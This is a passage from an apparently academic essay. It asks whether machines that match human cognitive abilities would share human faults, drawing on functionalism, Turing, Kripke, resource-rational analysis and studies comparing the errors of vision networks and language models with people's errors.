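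The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge can choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, 30 turns allow 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sequences of remarks, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, who was arguing about what intelligence is and needed the machine to be possible only in principle. But it does mean that a real program that can converse well across such a range must work out its replies from something far more compact than a list. There are many compact procedures, and we can't tell from the program's success which one it uses.

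In short or narrow conversations, a crude procedure can be enough to pass for human. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a therapist by fitting the user's sentences into templates and turning them into replies, and some users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. In a more formal test, psychiatrists couldn't reliably tell the conversations of PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient, from those of real patients.

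### Four kinds of evidence

Psychologists who want to establish strong equivalence can't look up a person's procedure the way programmers can look up a program's in its code, so they study the by-products of thinking, such as delays and slips. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, follows Pylyshyn in describing four kinds of evidence.

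Relative complexity evidence concerns which problems are harder. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later he showed them a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. Suppose people check the remembered list one digit at a time and stop when they find a match. If b is the time to check one digit, a is the time for everything else, and the list has n digits, the average times should be:

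digit on the list: T = a + b(n + 1)/2
digit not on the list: T = a + bn

If people always check the whole list, the time should be a + bn in both cases. Sternberg's results fitted this second pattern, which suggests that people keep checking after they have found the digit. Most programmers would make the search stop at a match, so their program would give the same answers as a person without being strongly equivalent to one.

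Error evidence includes the kinds of mistakes people make as well as how many they make. When people see letters very briefly, they mistake E for F more often than F for E. This makes sense if the visual system assembles letters from separate strokes, because an E without its bottom stroke is an F, while an F would need an extra stroke to become an E. A model that only measured how similar two letters look would have trouble explaining the difference, since similarity is the same in both directions. Pylyshyn cites work on subtraction in which researchers needed many detailed rules to explain children's apparently random mistakes. For instance, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will say that 52 − 37 is 25, but will get 57 − 32 right.

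Intermediate state evidence concerns the steps taken to reach an answer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. (A solver could start by working out that D + D makes 10, so T is 0 and there is a 1 to carry.) From one person's remarks they drew a graph of 238 states of knowledge, including dead ends. They then wrote a 14-rule program that accounted for about 80 per cent of the graph. Pylyshyn warns that people skip steps when they think aloud and may invent reasons afterwards.

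Cognitive penetrability tests whether an operation is basic. If changing people's beliefs alters the operation in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs, the operation must involve some reasoning, so it isn't basic. Stephen Kosslyn had people memorise a map, picture it and move their attention from one place to another. People took longer when the places were further apart, and he inferred that distance is built into mental images. Liam Bannon suspected that the instructions, which told people to press a button when they "arrived", had led them to think the journey should take time. When he asked only for the compass bearing of the second place from the first, the effect of distance disappeared.

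According to Pylyshyn, tests like these can only show that an operation isn't basic, because a cleverer experimenter may always find smaller steps inside one that seems basic.

### Does the evidence settle the procedure?

Buller doubts that timing, errors or spoken reports can establish which procedure a person uses without some knowledge of the brain. A procedure has no duration until something physical carries it out, so psychologists who use timing have to assume that more steps take more time. Fodor's token physicalism allows the same mental step to be one kind of brain process on Monday and another on Tuesday, perhaps at very different speeds. Seven quick additions might then take less time than three slow ones, and the table of steps for the multiplying programs would not predict how long the multiplication takes. Buller concludes that timing can count as evidence only if each type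 of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. He wants psychologists to study the procedures and the brain together.

He also argues that any theory of human arithmetic has to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes, so if several rival theories all do this perfectly, the mistakes can't help us choose among them. This is correct, but it applies only to theories that match every human mistake, and psychologists have none. Real theories start from a limited set of observed mistakes and predict others, and different theories can predict different ones.

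Buller cites experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people's spoken reports often left out things that had demonstrably influenced their thinking. People who had only read a description of the experiment predicted much the same reports, so the participants may have been offering a plausible theory of themselves. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied that reports are more reliable when people give them during slow, deliberate work. Buller answers that even an accurate report is too coarse, because someone who says "then I saw that this rule applied" has named the result of many smaller steps.

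His objection about timing is the strongest of these. The evidence is still useful, but the objection means that a claim of strong equivalence also needs evidence about the physical system. Researchers can record every intermediate value in an artificial network, which they can't do in a living human brain, though interpreting the values is hard.

### Agreement on a sample

Even weak equivalence is difficult to establish, because it covers every possible input and any test uses only some of them. Buller discusses an example of Owen Flanagan's that shows the problem. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns each of them unchanged. It looks as though it will always return what it receives. But given 6, it returns 126, because it has been computing

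f(n) = (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

For the numbers 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero and only n remains. For 7 the computer returns 727. Two systems that agree on a stated set of inputs are partially equivalent, and this computer is partially equivalent to one that returns every number unchanged. Longer tests don't remove the difficulty. Whatever finite list of numbers the tester tries, adding one bracket for each of them gives another function that agrees on the whole list and differs elsewhere. (Flanagan also considered a computer that ends with + (2n − n) instead of + n. It agrees with f on every input, but takes an extra step, so it is weakly equivalent to the original and not strongly equivalent.)

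Random sampling helps. If a tester draws 300 questions at random from a large collection and two systems agree on all of them, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the systems disagree on no more than about 1 per cent of the collection. But this result doesn't cover kinds of question that the collection leaves out, as the first five numbers left out 6.

The same difficulty is worse for organisational equivalence. In 1988 Putnam, by then a critic of functionalism, argued that one can describe almost any object as running any simple program by labelling the object's state at noon as the program's first state, its state a moment later as the second, and so on. Chalmers replied that the object would also have to make the right transitions from states it never happened to enter. A system with 1,000 components, each with 10 possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, so nobody could confirm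 its organisation just by watching it run.

### What similarity between AI and people supports

When people say a chatbot thinks like a person, their evidence is usually that it answered some prompts as a person might have. This supports partial weak equivalence on the kinds of task that people have tried. The match can only be loose, because two people often answer the same question differently. At best, the model's answers fall within the human range, or occur about as often as they do among people.

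Strong equivalence needs evidence about procedures. The parse trees that McGrath and Russin describe inside language models provide some initial evidence for one narrow capacity. But the methods that psychologists use on people don't transfer easily. A standard language model does a similar amount of calculation for each fragment of text it produces, whether the question is easy or hard, so it has no obvious counterpart to Sternberg's reaction times. The length of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers might serve instead, if the two measures could be shown to be comparable. That written reasoning also resembles a thinking-aloud report, and it calls for caution for a similar reason. Training has shaped it along with the model's other outputs, so it may be a plausible account of how to reach the answer rather than a record of how the model reached it.

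Nobody has shown that a language model is organisationally equivalent to a human brain at anything like the level Chalmers has in mind. A model's ability to converse like a human couldn't show it, since Block's table would produce the same conversation.

So step 2 is well supported only if "does what human cognition does" means giving similar answers on the tasks tested so far. Step 3 requires more, because functionalists define mental states partly by their relations to one another. Step 5 doesn't follow from similar answers either. If the tests compared only correct answers, the model's mistakes could still differ from a person's, as 329 differs from 326. If they compared mistakes too, the results are direct evidence about the model's faults, and calling the model equivalent to a person adds nothing.

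## What counts as a fault and where human faults come from

A fault is a departure from a norm, such as truth, logic, a goal or a design. The adder that made the two multiplying programs answer 329 and 326 always gives a total 1 less than the correct sum. It is faulty if its maker wanted it to add, but not if its maker wanted a device that adds two numbers and subtracts 1, so its wiring alone doesn't determine whether it is faulty. Anyone who accepts step 4, that human faults come with human cognitive states, therefore has to say which norm the faults depart from.

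### Turing's two kinds of error

In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) answered the claim that machines can't make mistakes. He thought it confused errors of functioning with errors of conclusion. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion is a meaningful output that is false. A machine that works exactly as designed can still make errors of conclusion, such as repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

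Philosophers often discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical descriptions with no parts to break, so by definition they never malfunction. Turing agreed that in this sense machines can't make mistakes, but they can still reach false conclusions. His more realistic example was a machine that draws general conclusions from particular observations, a method that is bound to produce a false one occasionally.

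In Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing argued that a machine programmed for this game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away. Its wrong sums would be errors by the norm of arithmetic but good moves by the norm of the game. He added that a mechanical fault would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake.

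Language models have a similar conflict of norms. Suppose nine writers in ten finish the sentence "Bulls get angry when they see the colour" with "red", which is a popular misconception. A model in training minimises its average error by giving "red" a probability of 0.9. It then does well at predicting text but badly at giving true answers, even though its hardware works correctly.

### What is a brain for?

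*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out an argument from a 1984 lecture by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke held that an object malfunctions only as an implementation of some program, and that the same object can implement several programs. We can ask a calculator's manufacturer which answers count as malfunctions, but nobody manufactured the brain, and Kripke thought this was a serious problem for functionalism.

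His example uses a made-up operation, "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. Every real device has limited memory and eventually breaks down, so none can multiply numbers of every size. The answers a device gives before it breaks down may fit both operations. If it had just fallen from the sky, we couldn't tell from its physical properties whether it was an imperfect multiplier or a nultiplier.

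Burgess traces the trouble to the word "function", which can mean a thing's natural activity or its intended purpose. Pumping blood is the activity of a natural heart, but it is the purpose of an artificial one because someone designed it for that. Burgess thinks natural selection produces activities but not purposes. Philosophers who define a thing's function by its evolutionary history would disagree.

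Even if they are right, evolution may supply a norm of survival rather than truth. An animal that sees something long and thin in the grass may be looking at a stick or a snake. If jumping away uses 1 unit of energy and a snake bite does as much harm as losing 1,000 units, the animal should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 1,000. Nearly all its jumps could then be false alarms, and an animal that jumped less often would be more accurate but worse off. The tendency to mistake sticks for snakes therefore isn't necessarily a fault by the norm of survival, even though each mistaken belief is a fault by the norm of truth.

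### Competence, performance and mistakes

One way to set a norm is to describe what a person knows how to do and treat departures from it as the result of other factors. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations. Recordings of ordinary speech are full of false starts and abandoned sentences, which Chomsky attributed to limited memory, distraction, shifts of attention and error. He thought linguists should first work out the rules that an ideal speaker knows.

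The sentence "The letter that the clerk that the mayor hired lost was mine" follows the rules of English, but most people have to read it twice. Chomsky attributes this difficulty to performance. A description of competence would include the rules that allow the sentence but not the reader's confusion.

We can't observe competence directly, only what people do. Kripke, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, pointed out that people are disposed to make mistakes as well as to get things right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the example of someone who answers 6 + 5 with 10, 6 + 6 with 11 and 6 + 7 with 12. If the rule she follows is whatever rule fits her dispositions, she is following a different rule perfectly rather than adding badly. We can call her answers mistakes only if we already know that she is trying to add.

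Asking what she would answer under ideal conditions doesn't help much. To add very large numbers, she would need a much bigger brain and a much longer life, and Kripke thought nobody could know how such a person would behave, or whether she would go insane.

*Answering Kripke's Skeptic* (2024) argues that "dispositions to make mistakes" are no serious difficulty for many accounts of meaning that rely on dispositions. A defender of such an account could, for instance, look at how the person reacts to her own answers. If she counts on her fingers, gets 11 and withdraws the 10, her disposition to correct herself is evidence that she was trying to add. This works well for slips, but less well for mistakes that people still defend after thinking about them.

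### The dilemma for step 4

The same choice, between everything people do and what they are trying to do, creates a dilemma for the argument about AI. According to step 2, the AI system does what human cognition does. Suppose this means everything people are disposed to do, including their slips and biases. Such a system would have human faults, but only because the definition includes them. We would have to check the system for those faults before accepting step 2, so the argument couldn't tell us anything new about them.

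If step 2 instead refers to an idealised ability, such as adding, forming grammatical sentences or judging odds correctly, we can test the system for that ability without looking for human mistakes. But the ability is defined without those mistakes, so having it is no reason to expect them, just as Marr's cash register can add but never makes the human mistake of forgetting to carry.

The argument seems stronger than it is because people easily switch between the two meanings. They accept step 2 because a chatbot can do what thinking is for, such as answering questions. They then read step 5 as though the chatbot had matched everything that human thinkers actually do.

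This objection to deducing faults from a shared function still allows some faults to be used as evidence of others. A teacher who works out from a few wrong answers that a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger can predict that she will answer 33 to 83 − 56. Similarly, if a machine shared several human mistakes and there were good evidence of a common cause, it would be reasonable to expect it to share more. But that prediction would depend on the common cause, which someone would have to find.

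### Errors as the price of an ability

A defender of step 4 could accept all this and say that some errors unavoidably come with the ability itself. On this view, anything that can judge odds quickly in a complicated world will sometimes misjudge them, so idealising the errors away leaves out something essential. Resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science, makes this idea precise.

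The older standard of rationality tells a person to choose the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the value u of each possible outcome o weighted by its probability:

expected utility of a = Σ u(o) × p(o | a)

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) recount in *Resource-rational analysis* that experiments found dozens of systematic departures from this standard and from logic and probability theory. They include anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to the starting number, and the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Herbert Simon had suggested in the 1950s that people with limited minds do well to take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths want to specify the limits and then work out the best way to think within them.

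Bounded optimality is a standard borrowed from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. The standard takes into account the time and computation that thinking requires, so a bounded-optimal program can give wrong answers. These wrong answers are errors of conclusion, but nobody could improve the program without changing the machine.

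Suppose someone has to choose between two options and can only consult memory, one past case at a time. Each case favours the right option with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the person goes with the majority. One case gives the right choice 70 per cent of the time. With three cases, the majority is right if all three favour the right option or exactly two do:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

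Five cases raise this to 83.7 per cent. The first two extra cases add 8.4 percentage points and the next two add only 5.3. Suppose a right choice is worth 100 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the person has to decide in advance how many cases to recall. The best number depends on how much time and effort each case takes.

| Cases recalled | Chance of a right choice | Average return if each case costs 5 points | Average return if each case costs 0.1 points |
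|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 65.0 | 69.9 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 63.4 | 78.1 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 58.7 | 83.2 |
| 31 | 99.0% | −56.0 | 95.9 |

If a chooser loses 5 points for each case it recalls, it does best to recall one case and be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If it loses only 0.1 points per case, it does best to recall 31, and its error rate is just under 1 per cent. Both choosers have the same goal, equally good evidence and the same rule for combining it, but the first makes about thirty times as many mistakes because it loses more points for each case it recalls.

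These mistakes are random, but stopping early can also produce a bias. Suppose people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, starting from a number they have just heard, and each step of thought halves the remaining distance to the truth. After two steps, someone who started from 20 is at 80, and someone who started from 180 is at 120. Each estimate is too close to its starting point, as in anchoring. After ten steps, both would be within 0.1 of the right answer.

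So some errors do come with an ability, but only in a reasoner with particular limits. Lieder and Griffiths treat human limits as fixed, and note that a large enough change, such as from brain development or exhaustion, may mean redoing the analysis. A computer differs from a rested adult much more than a tired adult does. To get from a shared ability to shared errors, step 4 would also need the premise that the machine has roughly human limits.

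The argument that a machine with human limits would make human errors assumes that those errors are good uses of limited resources. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from recommending a method to claiming that people are resource-rational. If he is right to separate the two, the method can show what an efficient mind with human limits would do, but not that people do it. Some human biases may be wasteful, in which case even a machine with our limits could do better without them.

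Other apparent biases may not be errors by the person's own norm. Lieder and Griffiths cite work suggesting that the gambler's fallacy makes more sense once researchers allow for differences between everyday environments and laboratory tasks, or between people's goals and the ones experimenters meant them to have. Resource limits might have little to do with the fallacy. In that case, we would need to know what environment the machine's training had prepared it for and what it was trying to do before expecting it to make the same judgement.

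### When the machine has different limits

In a separate paper from 2020, Griffiths traced much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. Unlike a language model, a person has one lifetime to learn in, one brain to think with, and only slow channels, such as speech, for passing on knowledge.

People generalise hastily partly because they have to learn quickly from a few examples. A child doesn't have time to collect millions. Someone who listened day and night to speech at 150 words a minute would need more than 12,000 years to hear a trillion words, and developers have trained models on more text than that. A system trained on so much text has less need to generalise from a few examples, though it may still generalise badly about subjects that the text rarely mentions.

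Machines still face a limit on computation, though a looser one than humans do. A company can run a model many times on the same question and take the most common answer, much like recalling more cases in the example above, but it has to pay for each run. If a quick answer is usually good enough, the company has a reason to stop early, and the resulting errors could look like human carelessness. Those errors would depend on the company's budget and might disappear when computing became cheaper.

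Developers can also copy a model's parameters exactly, whereas teachers can't copy their knowledge directly into students. Exact copying avoids the errors introduced when people pass a message along, but it makes shared mistakes more likely. If three reviewers each miss a flaw in a bridge design with probability 0.1, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only about once in a thousand times, while three copies of a model that always overlooks that type of flaw will miss it every time.

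A machine's own limits can also cause mistakes that people don't make. Many language models receive a word as one or more fragments instead of separate letters, which is one reason chatbots have miscounted the letters in common words. A child who can read those words can count the letters by pointing at each one.

### Where human faults come from

Different limits produce different errors, so "human faults" is too broad a category for step 4. The faults fall roughly into five groups by origin.

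Some faults come from limits that apply to any finite reasoner. Any method of generalising from incomplete evidence can mislead, however good it is. Turing also discussed his own 1937 result that any machine of a certain general type, even with unlimited memory, will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them. Critics took this to show that people are superior to machines. Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that another machine might answer a question that the first could not. The second reply also affects step 4, because we can be sure that a machine has some blind spots without having any reason to think they are the same as ours.

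Other faults come from a particular procedure, such as the child's subtraction rule. Anchoring is one of these faults if people make estimates by adjusting in small steps. Chomsky's work on sentences shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fault comes from a procedure or a general limit. Any listener with a finite memory will lose track of a sentence if enough phrases sit inside other phrases. But Chomsky noticed that people seem to have extra trouble when the inner and outer phrases are of the same type, like the two clauses beginning with "that" in the sentence about the mayor's clerk. Limited memory doesn't explain this. He suggested that people may find it hard to start a procedure for analysing a phrase again while they are still using it. Computers don't have to work that way, since programmers routinely write procedures that call themselves.

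Fatigue and the decay of memory come from the brain's physical material. A description of how to multiply doesn't include adenosine, the chemical that makes people sleepy. These faults look like Turing's errors of functioning, though Kripke would ask who decided that a brain is supposed to stay alert for twenty hours. Computers also have material faults, such as failing discs and overheated chips, but a file doesn't get vaguer with age as a memory does.

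Evolved motives are a fourth source of human faults. Someone who has sworn off sugar may eat cake because humans inherited an appetite that helped their ancestors when food was scarce. This is a fault by the standard of the person's own plan, and better calculation wouldn't prevent it. Motives can also distort judgement, as when people overrate their contribution to a joint project because they want the credit. Being good at the same tasks as humans wouldn't give a machine similar drives, though whether training could is a separate question.

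The last group of faults comes from upbringing and culture. Turing remarked that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The way they generalise may be ordinary, but they have met too few people who speak anything else. Children with the same minds in Montreal would reach a different conclusion. A machine trained on text by English speakers can pick up the same error.

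The table below shows which of these faults each grade of equivalence would make a machine share with a person. Here, weak equivalence is assumed to cover only the correct use of an ability, strong equivalence only the procedure behind it, and the organisational match is assumed to be with a particular person's brain. These assumptions keep the answers from being true by definition.

| Source of the fault | Weak equivalence | Strong equivalence | Organisational equivalence |
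|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of any finite reasoner | Only in kind: both must fail somewhere, but not on the same questions | Partly: the same problems take the most steps, but the machine may have more time and memory for them | Yes: matching parts run out of capacity at the same point |
| Particular procedure | No: another procedure can give the same right answers | Yes: the procedure produces the error wherever it runs | Yes: matching parts carry out the same procedure |
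| Material | No: a material that never tires can give the same right answers | No: the same procedure can run in a material that doesn't tire or decay | Only if the match is detailed enough to include the causes of fatigue and forgetting |
| Evolved motives | No: the same ability can serve different goals | No, unless a motive is itself part of the procedure | Yes, if the match includes the systems behind the motives and they receive the same signals from a body |
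| Upbringing and culture | No: a shared ability doesn't require a shared past, though training text can supply the same errors | No: the same procedure can work from different beliefs | Yes at first: the match includes what the person has learned, but later experience may differ |

The evidence for current language models supports at most a partial version of weak equivalence, so only entries in the first of these columns apply to them.

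We can sometimes find the source of a fault by seeing what removes it. A doctor who misjudges the odds of a rare disease at the end of a night shift might do better after some sleep, with another ten minutes to think, or after a course in statistics. Each remedy suggests a different cause, and more than one may work. Developers can run similar experiments on a model by giving it more computation for each answer or by changing its training text. If extra computation makes the model take background frequencies into account, it was probably stopping too early before, but if only the change of text helps, it probably learned the mistake from human writing.

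## Measuring whether machines and people make the same errors

If two pupils score 90 out of 100 in an exam, their teacher can't tell from the marks whether they used the same methods. She learns more by checking whether they got the same ten questions wrong. Similarly, a person and a machine might each recognise 90 per cent of a set of photographs but fail on entirely different ones. Much of the work comparing errors item by item comes from vision research, where the same picture can be shown to a person and a neural network.

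### Error consistency

Error consistency, written κ, measures how far two observers succeed and fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies predict by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between people who rate the same things. Two observers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong, and

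κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent observers would reach by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Take two observers who each get 90 of 100 items right. By chance, they would both be right on 81 items and both wrong on 1, so they would agree on 82. Suppose they actually agree on 86. Then

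κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18 ≈ 0.22

They agree on 86 per cent of items but share only 3 of their 10 errors, compared with the 1 expected by chance. κ would be 1 if they shared all 10 errors and about −0.11 if they shared none.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, imagine an observer who copies some of another's results and answers the rest independently. They prove that κ is the proportion copied if the two are equally accurate. In the example, the second observer has in effect copied about 22 items from the first.

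### People resembled people, and networks resembled networks

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to sixteen convolutional networks trained to label objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Convolutional networks detect small local patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. The main experiments used unusual pictures, including line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

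For the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, average error consistency was as follows:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Researchers modelled CORnet-S on the brain, with internal feedback loops like those in the visual system. They called it the best current model of part of the primate visual system because it predicted well how neurons fire. But it made almost the same errors as ResNet-50, which has no such loops, and its errors were no more like people's than the errors of the much older AlexNet were.

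Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. They assume that similar strategies must produce similar errors, which is true only if the errors come from the strategy itself. In the earlier example, a person recalls three past cases and goes with the majority. Two people could follow that rule exactly and still make unrelated errors, because they would recall different cases. Lapses of attention have the same effect. Two people presumably recognise objects in much the same way, yet their κ was only 0.331. That figure is a fairer benchmark for a network than 1, but the networks were still far below it.

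A larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), collected 85,120 responses from 90 people on 17 sets of distorted pictures and tested 52 models. The best models matched or beat human accuracy on most of the sets. On twelve sets, though, the more accurate models' errors were no more human-like than those of the other models. On the other five (sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, shape-texture conflicts and blurred pictures), the more accurate models' errors were more human-like, especially among models trained on a great many images. One of these was CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text. On the sketches, a few such models shared more errors with people than with standard networks.

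Training data seemed to affect the models' errors more than their design did. Two very different networks trained on the same pictures made more similar errors than two networks of the same design trained on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn the same shortcuts from the same data. For example, if nearly every cow in the training pictures stood on grass, networks of any design might learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Such faults are more like those people get from their upbringing than those built into a procedure.

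### How much can κ tell us?

Most of these κ values came without error bars. Klein and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew a random sample of the original trials, with repeats allowed, and recalculated κ each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives a confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap the 2021 study found between people and machines. The researchers recommend at least 1,000 trials for each observer.

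Averaging over many sets of pictures gives a more reliable comparison than any single set, and it confirmed the main finding that people's errors were more consistent with other people's than with the models'. But the intervals for many models overlapped. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten except the leader could have been the second most consistent with people. So there is often little evidence for a claim that one network's errors are slightly more human than another's.

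Unequal accuracy causes a second problem, because it limits how high κ can go. In the 2020 silhouette experiment, people averaged 75 per cent and the networks 54 per cent. Even if an average network had been wrong on every silhouette that an average person got wrong, it would also have been wrong on another 21 per cent. They would have agreed on 79 per cent of the pictures, against an expected 52 per cent, which gives

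κ = (0.79 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.56

Two people of equal accuracy face no such limit, so κ can go higher in comparisons between people. A low κ between a person and a network therefore partly reflects how often the network fails, as well as which pictures it gets wrong. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does. Klein and colleagues advise researchers to choose pictures that observers get right about 75 per cent of the time.

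### Blurred pictures and false leads

More recent work suggests that part of the gap comes from the images the network receives rather than how it processes them. Imagen, an image generator, held the previous record for human-like errors, with a κ of 0.31. Some researchers had suspected that learning to generate images was the reason. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. So they blurred the test pictures before showing them to a version of CLIP, which doesn't generate images. Its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between people.

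They explain this by the limits of human sight. The eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing also remove fine detail, particularly when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity worked almost as well as the best blur. The network had not changed, so its procedure can't have caused all of the earlier mismatch. Two systems that follow the same procedure can still give different answers if one receives a less clear input.

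Blurring reduced the network's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, which is the human average. Wolff and colleagues think some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because a machine that sees better than people must be using features that people don't. If they are right, machines' errors may become less like people's as the machines improve, unless someone deliberately limits them.

κ also ignores what the wrong answer was. If a person mistakes a distorted dog for a cat and a network mistakes it for an oven, the measure counts that as agreement. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore added a second measure, misclassification agreement, which records how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. They also regrouped the pictures from the 2021 study by how hard people had found them, since a given amount of blur and a given amount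 of noise aren't equally difficult, and left out those that people could identify only by guessing.

On moderately hard pictures, people tended to fail on the same items and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues infer that a mild distortion can make one object look like a particular other object. Several models came close to people in how often they gave the same wrong answer, so mild distortions seem to mislead machines in some of the same ways. People agreed less about the wrong answer on the hardest pictures they could still recognise.

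The ranking of models also changed with difficulty. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately hard pictures, but the order reversed on harder ones. (A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.) Models trained on both images and language were the most consistently human-like, but none came close to the overall agreement between people. The models tested didn't include Wolff and colleagues' blurred version of CLIP, so the two results are compatible. A network that errs like a person on slightly noisy photographs may not do so on very noisy ones, so any claim of human-like error has to specify the conditions.

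### The same choice for different reasons

Errors are indirect evidence of how a person or network reaches an answer. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at which features of an object people and networks use. They started from 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 objects. For each judgement, a person saw three pictures, such as a guitar, an elephant and a chair, and picked the odd one out. For VGG-16, an image-recognition network from 2014, the researchers found which two of three pictures produced the most similar internal responses and counted the third as the odd one out.

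They then looked for a small set of features that would predict the choices, and found 68 features for people and 70 for the network. Most of the human features concerned meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a kind of food. Many more of the network's features were visual, such as roundness or greenness, or combined visual properties with meaning. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

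Given an orange, a banana and a basketball, someone who groups things by meaning would pick the basketball as the odd one out, while a system that groups them by shape and colour would pick the banana. If a grey brick replaced the basketball, both would pick the brick. Tests made up of trios like the second would suggest that the two work alike.

Even features that appeared to match human ones often didn't. In the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, Mahner describes a network feature that seemed to represent animals. It passed several of the usual checks, but a direct comparison with the human feature showed that it missed many animals and included many other things. A researcher who looked only at the pictures that scored highest on it would have concluded that the network had the human concept.

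This is evidence against strong equivalence between these networks and people, which would mean producing the same outputs by the same procedure. It may not apply to current models trained on language as well as images. VGG-16 was trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, a task that did not require information about what people do with a chair.

### When the errors are the target

A machine that made exactly the same errors as people could still use a different procedure, just as the two multiplying programs reach the same answers in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies.

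This is more than a theoretical possibility, because a developer can train a model to match human errors. Wolff and colleagues did so on a small scale, using gradient descent to find the image filter that would make their network's successes and failures match people's as closely as possible. κ reached 0.38, but they fitted the filter and measured the result on the same pictures, so the score doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. They also calculated that the highest possible κ with the people in the benchmark is 0.674, well above the 0.43 between one person and another. A plain list of answers could reach that score, and so err more like the average person than most people do, by being right on the pictures people most often get right and wrong on those they most often get wrong. Like Block's lookup table, the list wouldn't need to see the pictures or have any procedure for recognising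 what is in them.

If a network trained only on correct labels makes the same mistakes as people on new pictures, the match is better evidence of a shared cause than if the network had been trained to reproduce human mistakes. That cause might still be the pictures themselves, since a dog in thick fog is hard for any observer to recognise.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text, including the instructions and what each participant chose, then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15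 per cent of the total. Training took about five days on a single processor.

They trained it on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that differed from those in the training data. One used a familiar learning task but replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another asked people to choose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards, whereas the closest experiments in Psych-101 offered two. A third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101.

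The table gives the average error, −ln p, where p is the probability a model assigned to the choice a person made. A lower error means the model predicted people's choices better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Psychologists' model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
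| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

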